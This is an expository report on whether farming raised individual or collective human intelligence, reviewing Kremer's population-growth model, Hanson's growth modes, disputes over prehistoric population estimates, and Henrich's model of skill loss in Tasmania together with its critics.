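# Did the Agricultural Revolution Raise Human Intelligence, and Is Human Ability Near a Ceiling?

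## What the two questions ask, and the terms they need

The Agricultural Revolution, or Neolithic Revolution, was the change from hunting and gathering to farming and settled life. It began around 10,000 BCE, close to the start of the Holocene, the warm period of about the last 11,700 years. In *Why are the Danes so Individualistic?*, the economic historian Johan Fourie recounts that people took up farming in at least seven separate places, from the Middle East and West Africa to East Asia and Central America. The first farmers seem to have lived no better than hunter-gatherers, but they had more children, and over some thousands of years their population grew much larger.

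Researchers have asked whether farming and settled life made people more intelligent, made only their societies more intelligent, or did neither. They have also asked whether human thinking is already close to the best possible. On this second question, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the prospect of minds far more capable than ours, that humans are barely clever enough to have started a technological civilisation. Others think the best human reasoners have little left to gain.

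### How many people there were

Reliable population figures go back only two or three centuries. Earlier states mostly counted the people they could tax or conscript, and for the time before states there are no counts at all. Published estimates look like this:

| Date | World population |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1 to 10 million |
| 5000 BCE | 5 to 20 million |
| 1000 BCE | about 50 million |
| Year 1 | 170 to 400 million |
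| 2026 | 8.2 to 8.3 billion |

There is only one figure for 1000 BCE because estimates for that date are scarce, not because it is better known than the others. Our World in Data's *World population, comparison of different historical sources* (2023) lists the main compilations, including Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas, which puts the population at 4 million just before farming began and 170 million in the year 1. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compares such datasets and describes the method behind one of them as educated guesswork. For the present, the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, and *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS, gives about 8.3 billion. The United Nations (2024)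 expects a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The population estimates involve guesswork, but the increase is large whichever ones are used. Between the eve of farming and the year 1, population grew seventeenfold to four hundredfold, depending on the pair of estimates chosen. Since then it has grown another twenty to fifty times. Farming explains only part of that later growth, because industry and medicine account for much of it, though it is hard to see how eight billion people could live on wild food.

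### One person and a whole society

"Intelligence" can refer to a person or to a society, and the historical question has a different answer for each. In this report, individual ability means how well one person reasons, learns and solves problems, as far as tests or performance show. The effective intelligence of a society means how well the society as a whole solves problems and improves its methods.

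Bostrom lists three ways to raise a group's intelligence: add members, improve the members, or organise them better. Splitting organisation into stored knowledge and communication gives four sources of a society's effective intelligence.

- More people. There are more chances that somebody hits on a good idea, and less risk that a rare skill dies with the last person who has it.
- Abler people, whether their genes, their health or their upbringing made them so.
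- More stored knowledge. The wheel was apparently invented only once, in Eurasia, write Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*. Once it existed, the idea was easy to pick up from a working example, and later craftsmen put it into mills and clocks. Knowledge that builds up in this way until no one person could have invented it alone goes by the name of cumulative culture.
- Better communication, so that an idea reaches the people who can use it. Bostrom, in a short essay, counts scientific journals, peer review and even the norm against personal attacks in debate among the improvements to collective intelligence.

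Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that more communication is not always better, because a population in which everyone copies everyone can settle too early on an inferior solution. Their example is the electric car, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900 but nearly disappeared for a century after Ford's Model T, which was cheaper and had a longer range. They think, though, that for most of history societies suffered from too little contact.

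A hypothetical village shows how a society can improve while none of its members does. It has 100 adults, each with a 1 per cent chance of finding one useful improvement in a lifetime, so on average the village finds one per generation. Half of the finders die without showing anyone what they found, so over ten generations the village keeps five improvements. If the villagers start meeting every week to share what they have found, nothing is lost and they keep all ten. If the village also grows to 200 adults, it keeps twenty, although each villager's chance of finding an improvement is still 1 per cent.

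The village keeps *N* × *p* × *r* improvements per generation, where *N* is the number of adults, *p* is the chance that a given adult finds one, and *r* is the share of finds that survives. A village of 100 adults with a 2 per cent chance each, and no losses, would also keep twenty improvements in ten generations. An archaeologist who dug up all twenty could not tell from the count whether the villagers had become more numerous or more able. The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model of long-run growth emphasises *N*, because more people means more inventors and therefore faster technical progress.

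Real societies may gain much less from each extra person than the village does. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, one participant observed that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. Using four lists of significant advances, he estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had risen by about as much, which would leave the total number of advances unchanged. He blamed organisation, since scientists cannot read or absorb most of what their colleagues find. Others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said that each experiment he could publish had to be far harder than the last. The count is informal, and a list of "significant"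 advances tends to include a similar number from every period regardless of how much happened, so I would not rely on it.

 Even so, a thousandfold rise in population need not mean a thousandfold rise in problem-solving.

An individual's ability depends on the society they live in. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that written numerals and fractions let schoolchildren solve problems that the cleverest people of earlier societies could not have solved. The children themselves perform better, so farming could have raised individual ability through what people learned, without changing the brains they were born with.

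### IQ, standard deviation and heritability

An IQ score expresses a person's rank among people of the same age as a number. Testers give the same problems to a large sample of people that age, then scale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation is 15 points. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of spread, calculated as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. On a bell-shaped curve, about 68 per cent of people fall within one SD of the average, which for IQ is between 85 and 115. About 2 per cent score above 130, and roughly one in 740 above 145.

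Such a scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 130 is not 30 per cent more intelligent than one who scores 100. Average scores also change over time. Bostrom cites gains of about 3 points a decade over roughly sixty years, known as the Flynn effect, which seem to have stopped or reversed in Britain, Denmark and Norway. Researchers disagree about how much of the gains reflects better reasoning and how much reflects skill at test puzzles. In Henrich and Muthukrishna's view, IQ tests measure the skills that modern, schooled societies reward. That is a strong reason for caution when comparing scores between societies, but a weaker one when comparing people who went through the same schools.

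Heritability is the share of the variance in a trait, within one population at one time, that goes with genetic differences between its members. Variance is the square of the SD, so IQ, with an SD of 15, has a variance of 225. If heritability is 0.5, genes and environment contribute 112.5 each. If more equal schooling then halved the environmental part to 56.25, the total would fall to 168.75 and heritability would rise to 112.5 ÷ 168.75, or 0.67, even though nobody's genes had changed. For the same reason, a high heritability does not fix a trait's average. Height is highly heritable, but generations still grow taller when they are better fed.

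All evidence on prehistoric mental ability is indirect, because psychologists developed IQ tests only in the twentieth century. Even if we could test a prehistoric forager, someone who had never seen a school or a printed diagram would do badly for reasons that have little to do with how well he reasoned about his own world. Researchers instead measure skulls, study tools, and compute polygenic scores from ancient DNA. A polygenic score is a sum over many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in living people. Each method relies on an assumed link between the evidence and mental ability, and that link may not have held 10,000 years ago.

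### Limits of the brain, of the task and of any reasoner

"Near the ceiling" can mean at least three things.

A biological limit is the most that a brain built of neurons in a human body could achieve. Signal speed, for example, limits how large a brain can be. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second at most. If any two parts of a brain must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be no more than 0.6 metres apart, since the signal has 5 milliseconds each way. A sphere of that diameter holds about 0.11 cubic metres, which is the bound Bostrom gives. This is about eighty times the volume of a human brain, so other constraints must limit brain size first.

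A task limit is the best score any player or solver could reach on a task. In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A bright child can learn to play perfectly, and a greater intellect could do no better against a perfect opponent.

A limit on any reasoner applies to every thinking system, whatever it is made of, given its information and resources. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can correctly determine for every computer program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever, and using a bigger or faster computer does not change this.

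Arguments about a human ceiling often switch from one of these to another. The child's perfect record at noughts and crosses is not evidence that her brain is near its biological limit, or that she would match a better mind at anything harder. A subtler example comes from the theory of computation. Some argue that because a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out by hand anything a computer can compute, no machine could think anything that humans cannot. Bostrom accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion, because real thinkers have finite memory and time. He writes that one could teach a person with an IQ of 85 to follow the steps of a universal computer, but that person would presumably never work out general relativity alone.

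### Why the two questions belong together

Bostrom's own remarks on prehistory concern societies. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains. "Current" here means the early twenty-first century, and a 50 per cent rise in world population from that level would fall far short of the definition. But world population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages before the Holocene, and he writes that on that ground alone today's collective intelligence could count as "approaching superintelligence relative to a Pleistocene baseline". He adds that spoken language, and perhaps cities, writing and printing, may each have given a boost of similar importance. This tentative claim does not require any change in individual ability. It also does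 not imply that modern societies are wise or happy, since Bostrom allows that a collectively brilliant society could get the most important things wrong.

If he is right about societies, and individual ability stayed about where it was, the last 12,000 years would show what more minds of the same quality can do with more knowledge and better communication. The results are impressive, but they would tell us little about what better minds could do. Bostrom expects better minds to have different effects from more minds. He suggests that an office full of hacks could not have produced *In Search of Lost Time*, and some problems may be beyond any number of ordinary people because the problems do not break into parts that can be solved and checked separately.

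If farming raised individual ability, history would include at least one case of people becoming more able, although the effects of that change would still have to be separated from the effects of having more people. If humans are already near a limit that applies to any reasoner, greater individual ability would add little, and most of the remaining room for improvement would be in the number of minds, what they know and how well they communicate.

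## Population and invention on continents cut off from one another

If more people means more inventors, large populations should have improved their tools and crops faster than small ones. Kremer (1993) modeled this idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested it on a million years of population estimates and on five regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age.

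He starts from the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one farmer can use a plough design without making it less available to others. Inventing the plough also takes the same work whether a thousand people use it or a million. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and every member can use all of them.

### From inventors to population growth

Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of people. With land fixed, Kremer writes total output as

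*Y* = *A* × *L*^α

where α lies between 0 and 1. Each extra person then adds less than the one before, because everybody shares the same fields. Income per head is *Y*/*L* = *A* × *L*^(α−1).

His second assumption, taken from Thomas Malthus, is that when income per head rises above some steady level, population grows until income falls back to it. That level is usually called subsistence, though it need not mean the edge of starvation. If income per head always returns to it, population *L* must be proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)), where *A* is technology and 1−α is the share of output that goes to land. He regards a third as a generous estimate of that share. With a share of a third, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

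The third assumption is about invention:

d*A*/d*t* = *gAL*

Here *g* is the research productivity of one person, which he takes to be the same in small and large populations. Dividing by *A* shows that technology grows at the rate *gL*. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast, so

(d*L*/d*t*)/*L* = *gL*/(1−α)

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date if its rate of increase is proportional to a power of its size greater than one. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated an equation of this sort and got an infinite world population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer presumes they were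 joking. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, incomes rise, richer parents have fewer children, and population growth slows.

Up to the 1960s, the estimates fit the simple version well. Across 37 periods, he found that each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points higher per year. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the figure would have been zero.

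### Growth per head before and after farming

The parameter *g* includes individual ability. To separate it, let *q* stand for the average person's inventiveness, so that d*A*/d*t* = *gqAL*. The same steps give a population growth rate of *gqL*/(1−α), which is *gq*/(1−α) when divided by *L*. If farming had made people 20 per cent more inventive, this ratio would have risen by 20 per cent.

Dividing the growth rates in Kremer's table by the population at the start of each period gives the last column here.

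| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year (%) | Growth ÷ population (% a year per billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000–25,000 BCE | 1 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| 25,000–10,000 BCE | 3.3 | 0.003 | 0.9 |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| 5000–4000 BCE | 5 | 0.034 | 6.7 |
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.069 | 9.9 |
| 3000–2000 BCE | 14 | 0.066 | 4.7 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.139 | 2.8 |
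| 200 BCE–1 CE | 150 | 0.062 | 0.4 |
| 1500–1600 CE | 425 | 0.249 | 0.6 |
| 1960–1970 CE | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

Growth per head barely changed during the first five thousand years of farming. It then rose to about ten times its pre-farming level, but by Roman times it had fallen back to the pre-farming level.

Greater ability could, in principle, produce the rise. If only people with an IQ above 145 ever invented anything, raising the average by 12 points would give a society ten times as many inventors. But to explain the fall, the descendants of those gifted farmers would have had to lose the entire gain within about three thousand years, while cities, writing and metalworking were spreading. A likelier explanation is that farming was one enormous jump in *A*. Once people had crops and herds, they could feed many more people by clearing more land, and their numbers took thousands of years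 to catch up. The simple model has no such lag because population adjusts at once.

Even a cleaner pattern would be hard to interpret, because *g* and *q* enter the ratio only as a product. Better communication would look the same as greater ability, as it does in the village's count of improvements.

Dividing by *L* is also correct only if the growth rate rises in proportion to population. Kremer estimated the exponent on population at between 0.9 and 1.4, which is close enough to one. David Roodman, who has modelled world output since 10,000 BCE, puts the exponent for output at about 0.55 in a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. With that exponent, the growth rate divided by *L* would fall more than fivefold as population rose from 4 million to 170 million, even if no one's ability changed.

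The population figures are also very uncertain. The ratio of 0.9 for 25,000 to 10,000 BCE rests on a growth rate from the ecologist Edward Deevey. Using McEvedy and Jones's population for 10,000 BCE instead lowers the ratio to 0.4. For 4000 BCE, Deevey estimated 86.5 million people, twelve times the 7 million in the table. Errors of that size would hide a 20 per cent change in ability, or even a doubling.

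### Five regions and a natural experiment

Kremer's second test compares regions that were cut off from one another, so it does not need reliable population figures for every millennium. Around 10,000 BCE the polar ice melted and the sea flooded the land bridges, nearly ending contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors and their technology should have advanced faster.

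Isolation matters here because countries in contact borrow each other's technology. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, he points out, but Belgians used technology that people all over the world had invented.

| Region | Land (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World (Eurasia and Africa) | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
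| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | none | none |

Technology in 1500 followed the same order, with the Old World first. The Americas had farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked several tools that the mainlanders had. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer gives the island's area as 680 square kilometres in his text and ten times that in his table, but it is the smallest region either way. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

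The order would stay the same even if the population figures were far off. Multiplying the American estimate by five would still give only 1.8 people per square kilometre. But the densities of Australia and Tasmania overlap, and Kremer puts Tasmania lower only after allowing for the desert that covers much of the mainland.

He was less successful at predicting the actual densities. He gave every region the same starting density, 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose the value of *g*/(1−α) that produces the Old World's density in 1500. That value is more than six times the one he had found in the world population data. The model then yields reasonable densities of 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the real figure. If there were 10 million people in 10,000 BCE rather than 4 million, and if sub-Saharan Africa counts as a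 separate region, the prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2, which closes nearly half of the gap. This weakens the case for attributing the Americas' higher-than-predicted density to an effect of farming on ability, although Americans did take up farming.

The more serious problem is that land area brings advantages besides people. Eurasia had wheat, barley, cattle, sheep and horses. The Americas had maize and potatoes but few large animals that people could tame, and Australia had few plants or animals suited to farming. Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) is the best-known statement of this argument. Diamond adds that crops spread easily from east to west across Eurasia, because places at the same latitude have similar day lengths and often similar climates. In his account, a region's wild species determined whether its people could farm, and large populations came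 afterwards.

Kremer discusses differences in land quality but has no test that would separate the effect of more inventors from the effect of more useful species. He answers rival explanations in general by saying that a simple model drawn from existing theory already fits the facts, so there is little reason to give it up. That is a fair reply to an ad hoc explanation, but it is weaker against domesticable species, because people could not have farmed without them. The comparison covers only four or five regions, and bigger regions probably had both more people and more species, so it cannot settle how much each contributed. Neither explanation requires people on one continent to have been more able than people on another.

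### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to many of the same population estimates. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred model | When it became the largest part of the economy (preferred model) |
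|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 CE |

The doubling times refer to world product, the value of everything people produce. Hanson had 54 estimates of it, most from the economist Brad De Long, who had estimated early output from early population. Hanson first treated the world economy as a sum of separate economies, each growing at its own constant rate, so that the fastest one eventually becomes much larger than the rest. He chose the rates and starting sizes that minimized the squared errors in the logarithm of output. With logarithms, a 10 per cent error counts equally in 5000 BCE and in 1990.

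The sum needed four terms, and Hanson could find no natural meaning for the one that doubled every 58 years. It seemed only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. So he replaced the plain sum *x* + *y* with (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a), which needed only three modes. When *a* is 1, this is an ordinary sum. Larger values make the switch between modes more abrupt, and values near zero make it very gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson thinks farming displaced foraging sharply because the two competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

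His preferred model missed the data by 1.7 per cent on average, against 10 per cent for the best hyperbola. His model has more adjustable parameters and so should fit better, which makes the smaller error weaker evidence than it looks. Still, steady growth within a mode would explain the odd pattern in the growth rate per head. If farming raised the growth rate once and the rate then stayed constant, the rate divided by population would jump at the start and fall as population rose.

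Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that one is more likely to arise by chance in a bigger economy. He tentatively attributes the industrial mode to communication among specialists, because the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. His account does not require individuals to have become more able.

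### How much of the early data is real

Hanson and Kremer both rely on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for most of the period since 10,000 BCE, so their population estimates cannot confirm each other. The historian Sean Manning, quoted in Andrew Gelman's *Flipping the Narrative in 'Slouching Towards Utopia'* (2025), sees little value in estimating world population for 6000 BCE when scholars cannot agree within a factor of five on the population of the Americas in 1492. Where better records exist, as for England since Domesday Book, he finds cycles in which wages tend to fall as population rises. Those cycles support the Malthusian half of Kremer's model, but not a smooth acceleration in population growth.

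Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an ancient trend. He also thinks the model exaggerates how much of early growth came from innovation.

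Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors would tend to hide the pattern he found, in which small populations grew slowly. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. As for circularity, McEvedy and Jones seem to have assumed that population surged after a great invention and then levelled off, which would also make their estimates less likely to show a steady acceleration. Kremer got similar results from three other sets of estimates, and from the years after 200 BCE alone. But his defence doesn't cover the comparison of growth per head before and after farming. If the compilers assumed a surge after farming, the peak between 5000 and 3000 BCE may only reflect that assumption.

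A modest error in the population estimate for the year 1 is enough to remove the acceleration in growth between the start of farming and 1500. On Kremer's figures, population grew by about 0.04 per cent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.06 per cent a year from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, which is well within the published range, instead of 170 million, the two rates become 0.04 and 0.03 per cent.

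Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that this part of the record is probably too noisy to use, but not that this makes a few separate bursts of growth the better theory. He pointed out that growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, where the data are good, and that a theory with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size, when growth accelerates if the rate rises with size at all. He also defended Kremer's statistics as the only earlier work he had found with a proper check of its own errors. Yet when Roodman fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance of output as high as that of 1820, and he allows that growth may have come in episodes. Nobody in the exchange had good data for the millennia when farming began.

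Researchers also dispute whether income stayed at subsistence. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, says that average living standards seem to have risen very little for thousands of years. Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, finds that diets and health were typically no better in 1500 CE than in 4000 BCE, but estimates that houses and household goods had improved about threefold. If he is right, population growth understates technical progress, because some inventions made people better off without increasing their numbers.

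Radiocarbon dating provides evidence independent of the old compilations. Archaeologists count the dated samples, such as charcoal from hearths, that survive from each period and use the count as a rough guide to population. In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015) found that farming societies in Europe grew no faster than foragers in North America at the same time. In *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*, Bettinger (2016) reports that the foragers lived in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. Their numbers rose by 0.041 per cent a year, doubling about every 1,700 years.

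Charcoal dates are an imperfect measure of population because farmers and foragers build different settlements and leave different amounts behind. Christiano distrusts the method specifically for periods when people were changing how they lived. In Britain and Ireland, the number of dates rises sharply between about 4000 and 3850 BCE, just as cereal farming arrives, so a long-run average can hide a short boom. The American foragers may also have been filling a thinly settled region, which requires no invention. Equal growth rates also do not mean equal numbers, since farmers can live far more densely than foragers.

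At 0.04 per cent a year, a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE would grow to about 220 million by the year 1, which is within the range of published estimates. But growth cannot have continued at that pace for long before the Holocene, because two people would become 4 million in only 36,000 years. Population growth must therefore have sped up near the end of the ice age, and if Zahid and colleagues are right, it did so among foragers too. They suggest a changing climate or human biology as possible causes, according to Popular Archaeology's *Agriculture did not lead to increased population growth*. If foragers shared the speed-up, it could not have happened because farming made farmers more able.

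## Tasmania's tools and experiments on group size

In Kremer's comparison of regions, Tasmania had fewer people and simpler technology than mainland Australia. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the Tasmanians had once made better tools but lost them because the rising sea left them too few people to learn from. If he is right, their society became worse at solving practical problems even though its members were as able as before.

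### What the Tasmanians had

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot across a land bridge from Australia. The sea cut the bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago and gradually opened a strait 200 kilometres wide. When European explorers arrived in the eighteenth century, the islanders' entire toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, throwing clubs and rocks. Across the strait, Aboriginal Australians had almost all of the same items and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

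Bone tools are the clearest sign of a loss. Tasmanians were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in layers 7,000 years old, and fifteen in layers 4,000 years old. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Tasmanians had probably used some of them to make warm clothing. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and smeared grease or ochre on the rest of their bodies, while people in a similar climate on the southern mainland wore possum-skin cloaks.

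Fish bones also vanish from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, although fish had earlier supplied perhaps a fifth of the islanders' meat. The loss of fishing is less certain than the other losses. One archaeologist thinks the bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replies that never developing fishing would be just as puzzling on an island surrounded by fish. Over the same period the Tasmanians' stone tools became slightly finer, so there was no general decline.

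### How a small population can lose a skill

Henrich models how one skill, such as making nets, passes from generation to generation. *N* people practise the skill, and every learner in the next generation copies the best of them. Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but a few end up better, through a lucky mistake or an experiment that works.

When people copy a skill, the typical learner falls short of the best performer by an amount *a*, which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. Learners' results vary around that typical level by an amount *b*, which is large when people make very different mistakes. A wide spread makes an unusually good result more likely.

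For the spread Henrich uses a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. In such a curve the best of *N* results lies, on average, *b*(0.577 + ln *N*) above the peak, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that best person and forms a new curve, whose peak lies *a* below him. Since the mean moves with the peak,

change in mean skill per generation = −*a* + *b*(0.577 + ln *N*)

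Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel. Setting the change to zero and solving for *N* gives the critical population:

*N** = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577)

If *a*/*b* is 7, each learner has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of surpassing the person he copies, and the critical population is about 616. In a community of that size, at least one learner surpasses the person he copies in about 43 per cent of generations, and the gains in those generations make up for the losses in the others. If *a*/*b* is 9, the chance falls to about 1 in 8,100 and the critical population rises to about 4,550.

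Henrich starts with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He then excludes children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, which leaves about 800 learners. The table compares that number with a hypothetical 4,000 learners before the sea rose.

| Difficulty (*a*/*b*) | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
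|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 616 | +1.87*b* | +0.26*b* |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87*b* | −0.74*b* |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13*b* | −1.74*b* |

After the drop, the easiest skill still improves, but more slowly, while the moderately hard one goes from improving to decaying. This would explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools got better as their bone tools disappeared. The decay stops once people switch to a simpler technique that 800 learners can sustain.

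Henrich's model also gives a reason why reinvention did not restore the techniques the islanders had lost. A small population can lose a technique by chance if its few practitioners have no pupils, but over thousands of years somebody should think of it again. In the model, somebody may do so many times, and the technique fades each time because too few people are learning it.

Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. His equation would allow for a difference, because quicker learners would have a smaller *a*. Lowering *a*/*b* from 8 to 7 has the same effect as multiplying the number of learners by 2.7, so a richer toolkit alone, like Kremer's growth rates, cannot show whether ability or the number of learners changed. There is independent evidence that the number of learners in Tasmania fell, but none that their ability did. Henrich had no measurements of *a*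 or *b* for any real craft and hoped that experimental archaeologists would supply them.

### Did the Tasmanians need better tools?

Some archaeologists think the islanders gave things up because they were no longer worth the trouble. They suggest that grease may protect better than clothing in cold, wet weather, and that hunting seals and seabirds may have been a better use of time than fishing.

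Henrich answers by looking at people who lived in similar places. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is colder than Tasmania, and its foragers also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. They had bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn capes and moccasins. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools, four of which had no other use. Fuegians outnumbered Tasmanians by at least two to one and had kept in touch with larger peoples to the north. The Tiwi, by contrast, were about 5,500 people on two tropical islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. A comparison of 23 foraging peoples ranked the Tiwi and the Tasmanians joint last for the complexity of their food-getting tools.

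These comparisons make the cold an unlikely explanation. But they involve a handful of societies that differed in many ways besides population, and Henrich chose them to answer particular opponents.

### The case against the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made the fullest critique in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They point out that the bone point is the only type of artefact archaeologists know the Tasmanians definitely stopped making. In Henrich's model, the harder skills should be lost first, but bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the islanders still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters, mined ochre and performed many songs and dances, all of which were probably harder to learn.

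This is a serious objection. One possible answer is that tailoring was the difficult skill, rather than making the points, and people stopped making points once nobody could sew a fitted garment. That would make the missing points consistent with the model, but clothing seldom survives in the ground, so the loss of tailoring is itself inferred from the missing bone tools. The two sides also disagree about the boats. Vaesen and colleagues list seaworthy bark canoes among the Tasmanians' accomplishments, whereas Henrich describes crude rafts that women sometimes had to tow by swimming alongside.

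Vaesen and colleagues also reject the assumption that everybody copies the best performer, because children in many small societies learn mostly from their parents. When the critics simulated populations in which people learned only from a parent, or only copied whatever was most common, the effect of population size disappeared. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016), replied that Henrich had dealt with this in his original paper. If learners copy the best performer only a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*, so skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. Population stops mattering only when *p* is zero, and then skill never changes.

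The evidence on how people learn favours the reply, but less strongly than the algebra might suggest. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, first learn from their parents and later from great hunters and respected shamans. Some studies put the parents' share of craft learning at 70 to 80 per cent and others at about 5 per cent, so *p* could be small for some crafts and large for others.

Henrich's argument also requires that people eventually switch to something simpler when a skill begins to decline, but they can practise more instead. A fishing village whose catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 may keep using its nets, especially if it now has fewer people to feed, or it may trade for food. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) adds that the mechanism works as claimed only if the best performers are implausibly skilled.

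Henrich and colleagues replied that little in the theory depends on this one case, and they left the Tasmanian archaeology for a separate paper. They are right about the theory, but Tasmania had been its best-known example of a society losing skills over thousands of years.

### Counting tools on islands and continents

A more general test is to count the tools of many societies and see whether the larger ones have more. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd counted the kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools that ten Pacific island societies had at about the time of European contact, and the parts in each tool. According to the columnist Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap as sixteen. Societies with more people had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts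 on average.

Mark Collard and his colleagues had found no such pattern among 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world. Foragers' toolkits were instead predicted by climate and plant growth, which the researchers used as measures of the risk that food would run out. Where a failed hunt could mean starvation, it was worth making specialised tools with many parts. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that population did matter. Differences in population accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent of the variance in the number of parts, with all three quantities on logarithmic scales. Adding rainfall and temperature to the analysis did not weaken the relationship.

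Vaesen and colleagues counted eight tests up to 2016 that compared population with at least one other possible cause. Six did not support the population hypothesis. The two that did both covered people who produced their own food.

Henrich and his supporters explain the failures by noting that *N* in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which may be far larger than the group an ethnographer counted. Foragers on a continent meet and marry their neighbours, so a band of 500 may share the knowledge of many thousands. Islands provide a better test because contact is easier to judge there. Collard and colleagues doubt this explanation because they used the same kind of raw population figures for farmers and still found the effect. Their point has some force, but a raw count could be a fair guide to the number of people learning from one another among farmers and a poor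 one among foragers. Researchers have seldom measured contact, however, and until they do, almost any negative result can be attributed to hidden connections.

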